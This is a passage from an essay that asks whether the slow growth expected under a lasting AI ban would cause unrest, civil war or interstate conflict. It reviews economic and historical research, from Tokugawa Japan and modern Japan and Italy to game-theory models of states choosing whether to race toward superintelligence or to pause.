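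They also warn against reading too much into the fall of any one regime. If Taiwan's dictatorship had faced a 2% chance of collapse every year for reasons unconnected with its economy, it would have had an even chance of ending by 1995 without any growth. Over a century, a 2% yearly risk compounds to 87%. At that rate, most dictatorships would probably fall during a century-long ban even if the ban had no effect on them, and people might still blame slow growth.

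### Why people rebel

Economists have proposed two opposite links between income and civil war. Poverty can make people more willing to fight, because a young man who earns little on a farm gives up little by joining a militia. Economists call the income he gives up the opportunity cost of fighting. But greater wealth can also encourage fighting, because whoever captures the state or a valuable region gains its revenue.

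Dube and Vargas, in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, found that violence rose in Colombia's coffee-growing areas when coffee prices collapsed in the late 1990s, because wages fell and armed groups could recruit more easily. Violence also rose in the oil region when oil prices rose, because local governments had more money for armed groups to take.

Neither link clearly predicts more fighting under slow growth. Suppose a farm worker can earn 100 a year and could expect 90 from joining a rebellion, after allowing for the risk of death. If wages and government revenue both grow by 2% a year, the two figures are 181 and 163 after thirty years. If both grow by 0.3%, they are 109 and 98. The worker stays on the farm either way. If farm wages suddenly fell to 85 while government revenue held up, the worker could expect to earn more by joining the rebels. In this example, slow growth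 could make rebellion worthwhile only if it held back wages more than government revenue.

A third explanation is the strength of the state. Fearon and Laitin (2003) argue that income per person mostly reflects how well the police and army can stop rebels. Poor countries have weak police, and their counterinsurgency is often so brutal and indiscriminate that it drives local people to join the rebels. If this is right, a rich country under a ban would be fairly safe, since it would keep its police and roads even if it stopped getting richer.

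Blair, Christensen and Rudkin (2020), in *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?*, combined 46 studies that used changes in world prices to test the two links. On average, price changes had no effect on conflict, because different goods had opposite effects. Higher farm prices reduced fighting, since farming employs many people, and higher oil prices increased it, since oil employs few. Their estimate for farm goods implies that a 190% rise in coffee prices in the 1990s cut attacks in the coffee-growing areas of Peru and Colombia by 55%. But the farm effect is less certain than the oil effect, because it shrank by more than half and could have been due to chance when Blair and colleagues allowed the true effect to differ between studies.

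If there were no ban and advanced AI did most of the work, the economy would resemble an oil state in that much of its income would come from a source that employed few people. Seizing the government would become more valuable, and people might give up less in wages by fighting. A ban would prevent this, but it would also prevent the wealth that might let everyone live comfortably.

### Telling cause from effect

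Low growth and civil war often go together, but war also lowers growth. Fighting destroys crops and roads, and investors move their money abroad. This reverse causation would produce a link between low growth and war even if growth had no effect on war.

Researchers often try to rule out reverse causation by comparing war this year with growth last year. That is not enough, because people can anticipate conflict. If a factory owner expects a rebellion in the spring and closes the factory in the autumn, growth falls before the fighting starts, even though the expected rebellion caused the fall. Przeworski and Limongi's figures on democracies have the same weakness, because business owners who expect a coup may also stop investing.

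Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti (2004), in *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, used rainfall to study how growth affects the risk of conflict, because war can influence growth but not rainfall. Farmers in sub-Saharan Africa depend on rain, since the median country there irrigates only 1% of its cropland. Using data on 41 African countries from 1981 to 1999, they first estimated how changes in rainfall changed growth, and then how the part of growth that came from rainfall changed the risk of conflict. A typical swing in rainfall, of about 21%, changed growth by roughly one percentage point.

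"Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict" found that in African countries, a drop of five percentage points in growth raised the chance of civil conflict the following year by more than 12 percentage points. The average chance was 27%, counting every conflict with at least 25 battle deaths a year. The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from about 2 to 24 points. The effect was no smaller in the richer or more democratic countries.

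The rainfall method gave a much larger estimate of the harm that low growth does than a simple comparison, which found no reliable link. This is odd, because if war lowers growth, the simple comparison should exaggerate the harm. Miguel and colleagues blame poor African income statistics, which would hide a real link in the simple comparison, but they admit they can't be sure. They also describe their rainfall measure as a somewhat weak predictor of growth.

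The economist Antonio Ciccone objected more sharply to the measure. Rainfall tends to return to normal, so a year of ordinary rain after a very wet one counts as a fall. If rainfall goes from 100 to 130 and back to 100, the third year shows a 23% drop, although there is no drought. In *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, a comment on the original paper of the same title, Ciccone looked at rainfall levels instead. He disputed that the data showed low rainfall led to conflict, and argued that more rain was linked to more conflict. Miguel and Satyanath replied in *Understanding Transitory Rainfall Shocks, Economic Growth and Civil Conflict* that he had used faulty code and outdated conflict data, and that his result disappeared under obvious checks.

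Miguel and colleagues' findings, even if right, come from bad years in poor farming countries. Income per person in their sample fell by 0.5% in an average year, worse than anything the argument means by slow growth, and its growth rate swung up and down by about 7 points. They say their method is suited to finding short-run triggers of conflict. It would be a mistake to multiply their estimate by the 1.7 points between 2% and 0.3% growth and conclude that a ban would raise the risk of civil war in Canada by 4 points. The method can't be applied to rich countries, because rain has little effect on their growth. Miguel's later overview, NBER's *Economic Shocks, Weather, and Civil War*, notes that the link is weaker outside Africa, where fewer people depend on rain-fed farming.

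### Which civil war findings survive

Using world prices is another way to avoid reverse causation, since a war in a small country hardly changes the price of copper. Bazzi and Blattman (2014), in *Economic Shocks and Conflict*, used the prices of 65 exported goods between 1957 and 2007 and found that price shocks had no effect on the outbreak of conflict, even when the shocks were large and the countries were at high risk. Rising prices did seem to make existing wars somewhat shorter and less deadly. They found no stronger effects in very unequal, ethnically divided, undemocratic or African countries. In an earlier version, Bazzi and Blattman (2011) found little evidence that price shocks caused coups, and suspected that journals had favored positive results about political instability over null ones.

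Ciccone (2025), in *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War*, challenged this finding. Ciccone reanalysed the same data, for 118 low- and middle-income countries, and found that a one-standard-deviation rise in the prices of a country's farm exports cut the risk of a new civil war by about 30%. The results differ because the researchers averaged the prices differently. Bazzi and Blattman mainly weighted each good by its recent share of a country's exports. If unrest drives coffee farmers off their land, coffee's share shrinks and the average moves, even though no world price has changed. Ciccone kept each country's shares fixed, so only prices could move the average.

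That is a strong reason to prefer Ciccone's measure, but it may not explain the whole disagreement. In his 2014 lecture slides, *Commodity Price Shocks and Conflict*, Samuel Bazzi reported that he and Blattman had also tried fixed shares from 1980 and still found no effect on new conflict. He cautioned that failing to find an effect does not prove there is none. A sudden fall in farm incomes probably makes civil war more likely in poor countries, though economists still dispute how much.

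Hegre and Sambanis (2006), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Empirical Results on Civil War Onset*, tested 88 variables that earlier studies had used to explain civil war. Those studies often used different definitions of war and different periods. Hegre and Sambanis used one definition and one period, and tested the variables in many combinations. Low income and low growth both remained linked to the outbreak of civil war. So did a large population, recent political instability, inconsistent democratic institutions, a small army, rough terrain and warlike or undemocratic neighbours. Ethnic differences were linked only to smaller conflicts.

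The evidence that low growth causes civil war is therefore stronger than the evidence for most other suspected causes. But these tests do not rule out reverse causation, so a variable could pass all of them without being a cause. A low average growth rate can also result from a few disastrous years, and countries that had such years probably account for much of the link between low growth and civil war.

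The link between low income and civil war may not be causal, because poor countries differ from rich ones in many lasting ways, such as their borders and the habits of their officials, that could cause both poverty and war. *Population Size, Per Capita Income, and the Risk of Civil War*, a working paper from UNU-WIDER, a United Nations research institute, compared each country with itself over time and allowed for events that affected the whole world in a given year. The link then disappeared for the world as a whole, though it held in sub-Saharan Africa. Income may therefore be mostly a marker for strong institutions, as Fearon and Laitin think, and a rich country that stopped growing would still have those.

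Democratic institutions may also reduce the risk that slow growth leads to civil war. Bruckner and Ciccone, in *Growth, Democracy, and Civil War*, used commodity prices to study sub-Saharan Africa and found that lower growth made civil war more likely in non-democracies but not in democracies. Miguel and colleagues found no difference between the two, so the protection is uncertain. If it is real, civil war under a ban would be least likely in the countries that have debated a ban most openly, the United States and Britain.

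### Great powers that slow down

War between states works differently, because a government needs an army, money and a motive to fight another country. Growth affects all three, and researchers disagree about which effect is strongest.

*The Peril of Peaking Powers* (Beckley 2023) argues that the most dangerous countries of the past 150 years were rising powers whose booms "have slowed but not yet stopped" (abstract, quoted by the John Locke Foundation). The boom gives a country the means to challenge others, and the slowdown gives it a reason to act. Leaders fear unrest at home and rivals abroad, so they seize new markets or territory while they still can. Al Majalla's *The United States Should Fear a Faltering China* counts nearly a dozen great powers that had a long slowdown after a boom, and says that none accepted it quietly. One was the late nineteenth-century United States, which put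 down strikes with violence. Friedman uses the same years as an example of American intolerance.

Great powers have often fought and expanded during booms too, so a dozen cases that all went the same way don't by themselves show that the slowdown matters. That would require comparing how often the powers turned aggressive before and after it. Beckley also chose the cases knowing what happened next. In a review of a book that applied the argument to China, Responsible Statecraft (2022) objected to the book's reliance on historical analogy, particularly its claim that the coming decade would be as dangerous as the years before 1914 and 1941.

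Joshua Goldstein, who studied long economic cycles, and Charles Boehmer, who studied violent disputes between states, found that growth can pay for war. A country that keeps military spending at 3% of its output would spend 81% more on its armed forces after thirty years of 2% growth a year, but only 9% more after thirty years of 0.3% growth. Slow growth would limit what governments could spend on fighting, unless they took money from schools and pensions.

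Reverse causation can mislead here too, but in the opposite direction. A government preparing for war orders tanks and warships, which count as output. The economy then appears to boom before the war because the government has already decided to fight, as in Germany in the 1930s. This may explain some of the link between fast growth and war.

Beckley's argument and the idea that growth pays for war both imply that a country needs a period of fast growth to become dangerous. A country that has grown by 0.3% a year for three generations has had no recent boom to build up its army or raise its ambitions. The risk Beckley describes would therefore be confined to the first decades of a ban, when states still had the weapons and expectations they had acquired during faster growth. China would face this risk with or without a ban, since its growth was slowing before anybody proposed one. The United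 States could face it if a ban cut short an AI boom, although before the boom it grew by about 2% a year, too slowly to count as a rising power.

### A world without rising powers

In *The Stagnant Order and the End of Rising Powers*, an essay in Foreign Affairs, Beckley (2025) argues that the age of rising powers is ending. According to a summary by AEI (2025), the American think tank that circulated the essay, ageing populations and weak economies are slowing geopolitical change and creating new problems.

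The world he describes resembles one that a successful ban might produce, although he does not attribute it to a ban. Asked in 2026 whether such a world would be more peaceful, he said it could go either way, according to Tufts Now (2026). Rising powers demanding a larger place in the world had led to two world wars and the Cold War, so their absence might make the world calmer. But Tufts Now also reports a danger that Russia and China, which face economic and demographic decline, may try to upset the existing order before they become too weak.

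Slow growth could make war between states less likely by giving rivals less chance to catch up quickly. Suppose one country's economy is 100 and its rival's is 80. If the rival grows by 6% a year and the leader by 2%, the rival catches up in about six years, and the leader may be tempted to fight before that happens. If the rival grows by 0.5% and the leader by 0.3%, catching up takes about 112 years, so neither government has much reason to think that war would be easier now than in ten years. But slow growth also removes a reason for patience. A country that expects to grow can wait for the influence it wants. Without that prospect, it may conclude that it can gain land or oil only by taking them. Boulding made the same point about rich and poor within one country.

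The calm also depends on every large country growing slowly. If one stayed outside the ban and used advanced AI to grow quickly, it would be a rising power like those Salisbury faced, and its rivals would see it catch up or pull ahead within a few years.

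## Societies that have lived with little growth

Most of the studies of votes, coups and civil wars cover countries that expected to grow and had a few bad years. Before about 1800, hardly anyone expected growth. Historians have estimated national incomes from land registers, censuses and wage records, and these estimates give some idea of how people lived through centuries with almost no growth.

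### Growth before 1800

*Japan and the Great Divergence, 730-1874* (Bassino, Broadberry and colleagues, 2018) compares income per person in seven countries. The table gives its figures in 1990 dollars and the average growth rates calculated from them.

| Country | Period | Income at the start | Income at the end | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 1348–1800 | $674 | $1,974 | 0.24% |
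| Britain | 1300–1800 | $724 | $2,080 | 0.21% |
| Japan | 1280–1800 | $529 | $828 | 0.09% |
| Spain | 1300–1800 | $889 | $893 | 0.00% |
| Italy | 1300–1800 | $1,466 | $1,327 | −0.02% |
| China | 1020–1800 | $1,006 | $614 | −0.06% |
| India | 1600–1800 | $682 | $569 | −0.09% |

The Dutch and the British grew fastest, but by less than a quarter of a percent a year. The estimates for a world without advanced AI are all higher, at roughly 0.35% to 1.3% a year over a century. *When Did Growth Begin* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) estimates that English productivity did not grow at all before 1600 and then grew by about 2% a decade until 1800, which is as much as modern economies have often grown in a year.

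These figures are rough. For Japan after 1600, Bassino and colleagues allow an average error of 10% either way. But errors of that size at both ends of a 120-year period would change the growth rate by less than 0.2 percentage points a year, so growth would still have been slow.

Before the nineteenth century, average growth was close to zero, but economies swung widely from year to year. Broadberry and Wallis (2025), in *Growing, Shrinking, and Long-Run Economic Performance*, found that the economies of Britain, the Netherlands, Italy and Spain shrank in about as many years as they grew. Between 1700 and 1750, the British economy grew in 52% of years, by 2.85% on average, and lost most of the gain in the other years. Since 1950, rich countries have shrunk in only about one year in eight. Broadberry and Wallis attribute this change to the move out of farming, new technology, demographic change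 and government policies that steady the economy, all of which depend on stable political institutions. A rich country under an AI ban would keep these advantages. In the seventeenth century, a bad year could mean famine. Much of the unrest of that time was probably a response to bad years, so it is weak evidence about the effects of slow growth.

Peace and growth did not coincide in this period either. Japanese income per person rose by about 0.13% a year between 1450 and 1600, when rival warlords were fighting over the country, and by only 0.01% a year over the next 121 years, which were mostly peaceful. Chinese income per person fell by almost half between 1700 and 1800, a century of internal peace for most of the country. It then held steady for fifty years before the Taiping rebellion killed 20 million people or more. In the Yangzi Delta, China's richest region, income per person had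 jumped during the seventeenth-century war that brought the Qing dynasty to power. In *Innovation and the Great Divergence*, Broadberry and Zhai (2025) attribute the jump to a sharp fall in population, which left the survivors with more land each.

### The Tokugawa peace

Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed from 1603 to 1867, is the best example of a large country that hardly grew and stayed mostly at peace. Income per person did not grow until 1721, while the population rose from 17 million to 31 million. After that the population levelled off and income rose by about 0.25% a year, close to the 0.33% that Jones's model gives for a world where only people do research. Terrible famines struck in the 1780s and the 1830s.

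The shoguns kept peace between armies, but villagers often protested. The Japan Times' *Why didn't Japan have a revolution like France's* (2013) gives two counts of peasant uprisings under the shoguns, 2,967 and 6,889, depending on how violent an event must be to count. The worst were so violent that the threat of one sometimes made a lord back down. *The Demography of Sociopolitical Conflict in Japan, 1721-1846* (White, 1992) used a record of 7,664 conflicts, including peaceful petitions and lawsuits, over 288 years, or about one per province every three years. Conflicts among commoners tended to be more aggressive than protests against the government, which drew larger crowds but were relatively deferential. None of these conflicts overthrew the shoguns.

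The shoguns kept order by force and rank. Clark's *Japanese History* describes the regime as authoritarian and close to a military junta. The samurai, 7% to 8% of the population, policed everyone else and lived under different rules. The government made them live in castle towns, away from the land. Nobody voted on how to divide an income that did not grow. Tokugawa Japan is therefore good evidence that a stagnant society can avoid civil war for more than two centuries, but poor evidence that a democracy could.

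In 1600 Japanese income per person was about 62% of the British level. By 1846 it was 30%, mostly because Britain had grown. Western warships forced Japan to open its ports in the 1850s, and the old order collapsed in the following decade. Countries that kept a ban while others grew fast would run the same risk from stronger neighbours.

### Turchin's cycles of unrest

If near-zero growth was normal before 1800, it can't explain why some centuries were bloody and others calm. Peter Turchin thinks population and rivalry among elites explain more. *Secular Cycles*, his book with Nefedov, traces a repeating pattern in farming societies. Each cycle lasts about three hundred years, according to Slate Star Codex's review of the book. In the good phase, the population grows until land runs short. Wages then fall while landowners prosper, and more families join the elite than there are offices to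 fill. They compete for the offices, the state runs out of money, and civil war follows. The war kills so many people that land becomes plentiful again.

Turchin (2013), in *Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability*, turns the theory into an index of political stress, which multiplies three parts together:

| Part | What raises it |
|---|---|
| Popular distress | Wages that are low compared with output per person; a large share of people living in towns; a large share in their twenties |
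| Elite rivalry | Elite incomes that are low compared with output per person; many members of the elite for each government post |
| State finances | High public debt compared with output; public distrust of the state |

The index does not include growth. If wages and output per person both rise by 2% a year, or both by 0.3%, the ratio between them stays the same and so does the index.

Slow growth can still raise the stress index through debt. Suppose a government owes 100% of a year's output and borrows another 2% of output every year. If total output grows by 2% a year after inflation, the debt stays at about 100% of output. If output grows by 0.3% a year, the debt reaches about 149% after thirty years, which raises the index by nearly half. But an ageing population lowers the index. If the share of people in their twenties fell from 15% to 10% over the same thirty years, the index would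 drop by a third, almost exactly cancelling the effect of the debt.

The theory has had some success. Georg Orlandi, Daniel Hoyer and colleagues used it in 2023 to explain the fall of the Qing dynasty. They pointed to a fourfold rise in population, growing competition for a fixed number of elite positions, and a state short of money. Turchin's 2010 forecast that the United States would become unstable by about 2020 also looks prescient.

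Critics doubt that the index measures anything. Persuasion's *There Is No Surplus Elite in America* calls the American version "conceptually confused and empirically false". Turchin sometimes defines elites by income and sometimes by whether they hold a rare post, so his theory can be used to identify surplus elites in almost any period. He also dates American instability to the 1850s–1910s and the period since the 1970s, spans so long that most upheavals would fall within them. The article adds that American graduates are doing well, with a median household income of $117,600 against $80,610 for all households.

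This last objection is weaker in a slow economy. Persuasion accepts that unmet expectations can destabilise a country. In South Korea in 1960, law schools produced about eighteen times as many graduates as the profession could absorb. American graduates have avoided that problem because the economy keeps creating well-paid jobs for them. If slow growth ended this job creation, a country that sent half its young people to university could end up closer to South Korea's situation in 1960.

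White's Japanese data test the population part of Turchin's theory more directly. Provinces whose population grew faster did not have more conflict, and those with less food per person had slightly less conflict. White suggests that the link with food may be spurious, and political protest hardly varied with food per person. Turchin's theory is about whole states over centuries, though, so it could be right even if it fails for provinces. Pressure on farmland would matter little under an AI ban in rich countries with falling birth rates, where elite rivalry and public debt would matter more.

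### Japan since 1990 and Italy since 2000

Two rich democracies have recently had a generation of weak growth, but only Italy's growth was weak enough to count as slow in the argument's sense.

| | Japan since 1990 | Italy since 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Output per person | Grew about 0.8% a year up to 2019 | No higher in 2019 than in 2000 |
| Output per worker | Rose, by roughly a third per working-age adult from 1998 to 2019 | Slightly lower in 2019 than in 2000 |
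| Public debt | From about two-thirds of a year's output to more than twice a year's output | From about 109% of a year's output to about 135% |
| Governments | One party in power for all but about four years | Twelve governments between 2001 and 2022 |
| Turnout at general elections | 73% in 1990, 53% in 2014 | 81% in 2001, 64% in 2022 |
| Radical parties | Marginal for three decades; about an eighth of the party-list vote in 2025 | About half the vote in 2018; 26% for the hard right in 2022 |
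| Violence | Police recorded about 80% fewer crimes in 2021 than in 2002 | Murders fell from about 1,900 in 1991 to about 300 a year |

Japan's stagnation is partly an effect of ageing. The share of people aged 65 or over rose from 9% in 1980 to 23% in 2010, according to Chatham House's *Japan* (2013), so each worker's output had to support more people. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, Gustavo Ventura and Wen Yao found that output per working-age adult rose slightly more in Japan than in the United States between 1998 and 2019. But Japanese pay hardly rose for thirty years after adjusting for inflation, so workers did feel some of the effects of slow growth.

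Japanese voters responded to slow growth mostly by losing interest in politics. Japan had six prime ministers between 2006 and 2012, but the Liberal Democratic Party kept returning to power while fewer people voted. Trust in politicians had been low for decades. When the political scientist Susan Pharr compared Japanese polls with news reports from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, she found that distrust followed scandals more closely than the economy. The worst political violence was the nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995, carried out by a religious cult, and the murder of the former prime minister Shinzo Abe in 2022 by a man with a grudge against a church. The anti-immigration party Sanseito broke through only in 2025, when living standards had fallen after decades of standing still because prices had been rising faster than wages.

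Italy did worse. Trust in parliament, never high, sank during the debt crisis of 2011 to 2013. In 2018 about half of voters chose the Five Star Movement, which had campaigned against the whole political class, or the anti-immigration League. In 2022 Giorgia Meloni's Brothers of Italy, whose roots go back to a party founded by former fascists, rose from 4% to 26% of the vote and took office. The political system survived. Parties that lost elections left office, and Meloni kept Italy in the euro. Governments had fallen just as often during the postwar boom, and political violence was far worse in the 1970s, when left-wing and neo-fascist groups killed hundreds of people while income per person grew by about 3% a year.

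It is hard to say how much of the radical vote came from stagnation. The far right has also grown fast in Germany, where income rose a good deal after 2000. Stagnation would account for less than one percentage point of the Italian swing on Brueckner and Gruener's estimate. Stagnation probably helped these parties, but so did the migration of the 2010s and the spending cuts that followed the debt crisis.

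Both countries also had help that a world under a ban might lack. Their neighbours kept growing. Hundreds of thousands of young Italians moved abroad for work, which relieved pressure at home, and in 2012 the European Central Bank lowered Italy's borrowing costs by promising to do whatever it took to save the euro. Japan started out very rich and had invested heavily abroad, so it earned income from growth elsewhere. If the whole world grew slowly, the young would have fewer places to go and foreign investments would earn less, though no country would have a faster-growing neighbour to envy.

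Japan and Italy probably also stayed calm because their populations are old, and older people rarely riot. Italy has been ageing almost as fast as Japan, according to *The Unprecedented Shift in Japan's Population*. Japan and Italy are a poor guide to how a worldwide ban would affect countries such as Nigeria and Pakistan, where a large share of people are young and few have savings to fall back on.

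### Whether people would get used to slow growth

If slow growth causes unrest by disappointing people, the unrest may fade as they come to expect less. Suppose people expect their income to grow by 2% a year, get 0.3%, and each year move their expectation a tenth of the way towards the actual rate. Growth would fall short of their expectations by 1.7 percentage points at first, 0.6 after ten years and 0.2 after twenty. If growth instead slipped from 1% to 0.5% over 33 years, as one scenario from Jones's model suggests, the shortfall would never exceed about 0.15 points. On this account, the risk of unrest comes during the transition to slower growth and is small if the transition is gradual.

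Some evidence fits the idea that instability comes from the transition to slow growth. Funke and colleagues found that far-right parties' gains after a financial crisis fade within a decade. But Italy's radical vote peaked about twenty years into its stagnation, so either the transition can take a generation or something else caused the peak.

This reasoning also assumes that people judge their income against what they expected. If they judge it against their parents' income, slow growth gives every generation little improvement. At 0.3% growth, even the great-grandchildren of those who agreed to a ban would be only 8% better off than their parents had been 25 years earlier. They might not feel cheated, because they would have known nothing else. But if Friedman is right that people care more about outdoing their neighbours when they gain little on their parents, they would be as anxious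 to do so as the first generation.

People may never stop comparing themselves with others. Rafael Di Tella, John Haisken-DeNew and Robert MacCulloch followed 7,812 Germans from 1984 to 2000. A rise in income made people happier, but the effect mostly wore off within about four years. They found no clear sign that people got used to a rise in status, which they measured by the prestige of a person's job. Prestigious jobs are limited, so people would still compete for them under a ban. People also compete for them in growing economies, however, so this supports the argument against a ban only if the competition gets worse when growth slows. The study can't show whether it does, because Germany's economy was growing throughout.

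Pre-industrial societies managed this contest by limiting who could take part. Tokugawa law divided people into hereditary classes, and villagers elsewhere used gossip and fear of witchcraft to discourage ambition. A modern democracy would have to find another way. *Crises Averted*, a 2025 paper from researchers who share Turchin's approach, includes early Republican Rome among the societies that reformed in time to escape a crisis, which suggests that a country can avoid a crisis through reform without modern growth.

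### Economies designed not to grow

Daly, who advocated a planned steady state, thought that examples like Italy were irrelevant to it. In Daly (2008), a paper for Britain's Sustainable Development Commission, he compared a growth economy to an aeroplane, which crashes if it tries to hover, and a steady state to a helicopter, which is designed to hover. In *From a Failed-Growth Economy to a Steady-State Economy* (Daly 2010), he described a depression as a failed growth economy, and a steady state as an economy that keeps a constant and sufficient stock of wealth and people for a long time.

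Many countries' pension systems depend on growth. Today's workers pay for today's pensioners, so what people get back depends on how fast total wages grow between their working years and their retirement. If total wages grow by 2% a year for thirty years, each 100 paid in comes back as about 181. At 0.3% growth, it comes back as about 109. If pay rises by 0.3% a year but the workforce shrinks by 1%, it comes back as about 81. Japan is close to that last case, since *Japan's Coming Population Implosion* puts the fall in its working-age population at about 1% a year between 2015 and 2040. A government could raise the retirement age or pay smaller pensions to the better off, but the people who lost money would vote against it.

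Economists have tried to model economies designed to work without growth. Peter Victor simulated the Canadian economy and found that unemployment and poverty rose sharply if growth stopped abruptly. Both fell if the government instead phased growth out over years, shortened working hours and spent more on fighting poverty, even though output levelled off. In a 2025 review of the field in The Lancet Planetary Health, Giorgos Kallis, Jason Hickel and colleagues described several models of this kind, along with policies that make welfare less dependent on growth, but listed the politics of the transition among the open questions.

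The argument against a ban depends on whether a society can stay politically stable with little growth. Victor's model assumes that a government can redistribute income and stay in power, which Boulding thought would be the hard part. The evidence from research on degrowth, the planned shrinking of rich economies, is also thin. Ivan Savin and Jeroen van den Bergh examined 561 studies and found that almost 90% offered opinions rather than analysis.

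An AI ban would not by itself make an economy able to work without growth. Daly wanted governments to plan for the end of growth, while most supporters of a ban hope that growth will continue in other industries, or that AI development will resume once it is safe. A government that expects growth to return has little reason to fight its pensioners over reforms that prepare the economy to do without it. If the ban lasted a century, growth would slow every decade while the economy still depended on it.

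### From decades to centuries

Japan since 1990 and Italy since 2000 together give about 62 years of slow growth in which neither democracy fell. That is too short to rule out a risk of collapse of nearly 5% a year, at which fewer than one democracy in a hundred would survive a century. The real risk is surely much lower, because rich democracies have rarely fallen, but two countries are too few to tell how much lower. Both also have ageing populations, were already rich when growth slowed and are under American military protection, so they are closer to one case than to two.

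The longer records come from societies very unlike modern ones. Every mass democracy developed after 1750, alongside modern economic growth. Athens, Venice and the Swiss cantons governed themselves for long periods without such growth, but they were small and let only a minority vote. Nobody knows how a country of 300 million voters would divide a fixed income for five generations. Such a country would also have advantages, however. In 1700 one bad harvest could leave people hungry, and most could not read, whereas citizens of a rich country under a ban would have hospitals, schools and savings that earlier stagnant societies lacked.

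Weapons have also changed. Most Tokugawa rebels were villagers with farm tools, and the damage usually stayed local. A handful of people with an engineered virus, the disaster Alexander fears most, could now do more harm than every rebellion in Japanese history, so even unrest as rare as it was under the shoguns might be too dangerous. Governments also have stronger tools, such as armed police and street cameras. A government that feared such an attack could use them to keep order for a very long time, though its people would live under tight control, as Tokugawa commoners did.

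## When a state would gain by leaving an AI ban

An AI ban could make a country poorer and its people angrier and still last, as long as no government thinks it would do better by leaving. The gain from leaving depends on the benefits and dangers of advanced AI and on how rivals would respond. Several researchers have modelled this choice as a game between two states, but they had in mind a race to build superintelligence, not a long stagnation. Their models therefore need adapting before they can be used to test the third premise, that slow growth raises the pressure to defect.

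### Two states that can race or pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two rival powers that each choose either to race towards superintelligence or to pause. A state that builds it first and safely gets 1, and its rival gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. The loser therefore gets nothing if *W* = 1 and does as well as the winner if *W* = 0. If the winner loses control of its superintelligence, both states suffer a harm *C*, which can be greater than 1 because extinction could be much worse than victory is good. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control, while one that wins after pausing has none.

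Each state's chance of winning also depends on the leader's capability lead, Δ, and on technical uncertainty, σ. The higher σ is, the less a lead matters. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which is one half when the two are level. A state that races against a pausing rival multiplies its odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ).

Suppose the two states are level, *W* is 1 and σ is 0.1. If both pause, each can expect 0.5. A state that races alone wins 82% of the time and can expect 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), which is more than 0.5 as long as *C* is below about 1.6. If the rival is already racing, a state does better to race too unless *C* is above about 8.9. The model has four possible outcomes:

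| Outcome | What the states do | When it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | *C* is low (below 1.6 in the example) |
| Trust | Both pause if each expects the other to; otherwise both race | *C* is in between (1.6 to 8.9) |
| Safe harmony | Both pause | *C* is high (above 8.9) |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | One state is well ahead and *C* is moderate |

Subversion happens because the leader has less to gain from speed than the laggard does. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both make the same choice, it prefers to pause, whatever the laggard does, once *C* is above about 1.4. The laggard pauses only if *C* is above about 3.6. Between these values, the leader pauses and the laggard tries to overtake it.

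Pausing becomes easier if winning matters less or technical uncertainty is greater. For two evenly matched states, mutual trust becomes possible at a *C* of about 0.8 instead of 1.6 if either *W* (how much winning matters) falls to 0.7 or σ (technical uncertainty) rises to 0.2.

The 15% risk is a judgement based on surveys. In one, between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster such as a permanent loss of human control. In an older survey, experts put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments are coming to see *C* as higher, citing open letters, opinion polls and the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023. This evidence shows that concern has grown, but not whether governments would put *C* nearer to 1 or to 9. Two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future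 of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI controls.

### What a pause is worth

The model's mutual pause differs greatly from a lasting ban. When both states pause, the leader's payoff is *P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *W*), where *P* is its chance of winning. This is the payoff of a race that somebody wins safely. Two level states each get 0.5 because each has an even chance of total victory, whereas under a lasting ban nobody wins and both must live without superintelligence. The model also attaches no penalty to slow growth while the states wait, so it suits a pause of a few years better than a ban that lasts for generations.

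Slow growth can enter through a simple change. Let *v* be the value of life under a lasting ban, on the same scale, and suppose that a state is sure it would win if it left. It would then have an 85% chance of a success worth 1 and a 15% chance of a catastrophe that costs *C*, so it gains by leaving if

0.85 − 0.15*C* > *v*

For example, if *v* is 0.5, the state stays in the ban only if it thinks *C* is above about 2.3. If slow growth lowers *v* to 0.2, it stays only if it thinks *C* is above about 4.3. A government that set *C* at 3, meaning it thought catastrophe would be three times as bad as success would be good, would stay in the first case and leave in the second.

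The same calculation with other assumptions gives these results:

| Situation of the state | *C* needed to keep it in if *v* = 0.5 | If *v* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sure of winning, 15% risk | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| 60% chance of winning, 15% risk | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| Sure of winning, 30% risk | 0.7 | 1.7 |

In the second row, leaving the ban starts a race, and the state gets nothing if its rival wins. It will stay in a ban it finds tolerable even if it barely fears catastrophe, but if life under the ban gets much worse, it will stay only if it does fear catastrophe. In the third row, the greater danger halves the effect of slow growth.

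Nobody knows what *v* would be, but 0.2 is very low. On this scale, 0 is the position of a country that has lost everything to a victorious rival, so people at 0.2 would find life under the ban only a little better than defeat. Slow growth alone would hardly make a rich country that miserable, since incomes still rise at 0.3% a year. *v* could also fall if voters came to believe that advanced AI would make them ten times richer, because their present life would be worth less by comparison. But *C* is also measured against the value of success, so the same belief would make catastrophe look smaller on this scale.

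### Income while the states wait

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the American think tank RAND, come closer to modelling slow growth. In their game, two countries choose between cautious and accelerated development in each round until one of them builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do most or all human mental work. Until then, each country earns an interim return from its AI industry every round. Slow growth would lower the return from mutual caution.

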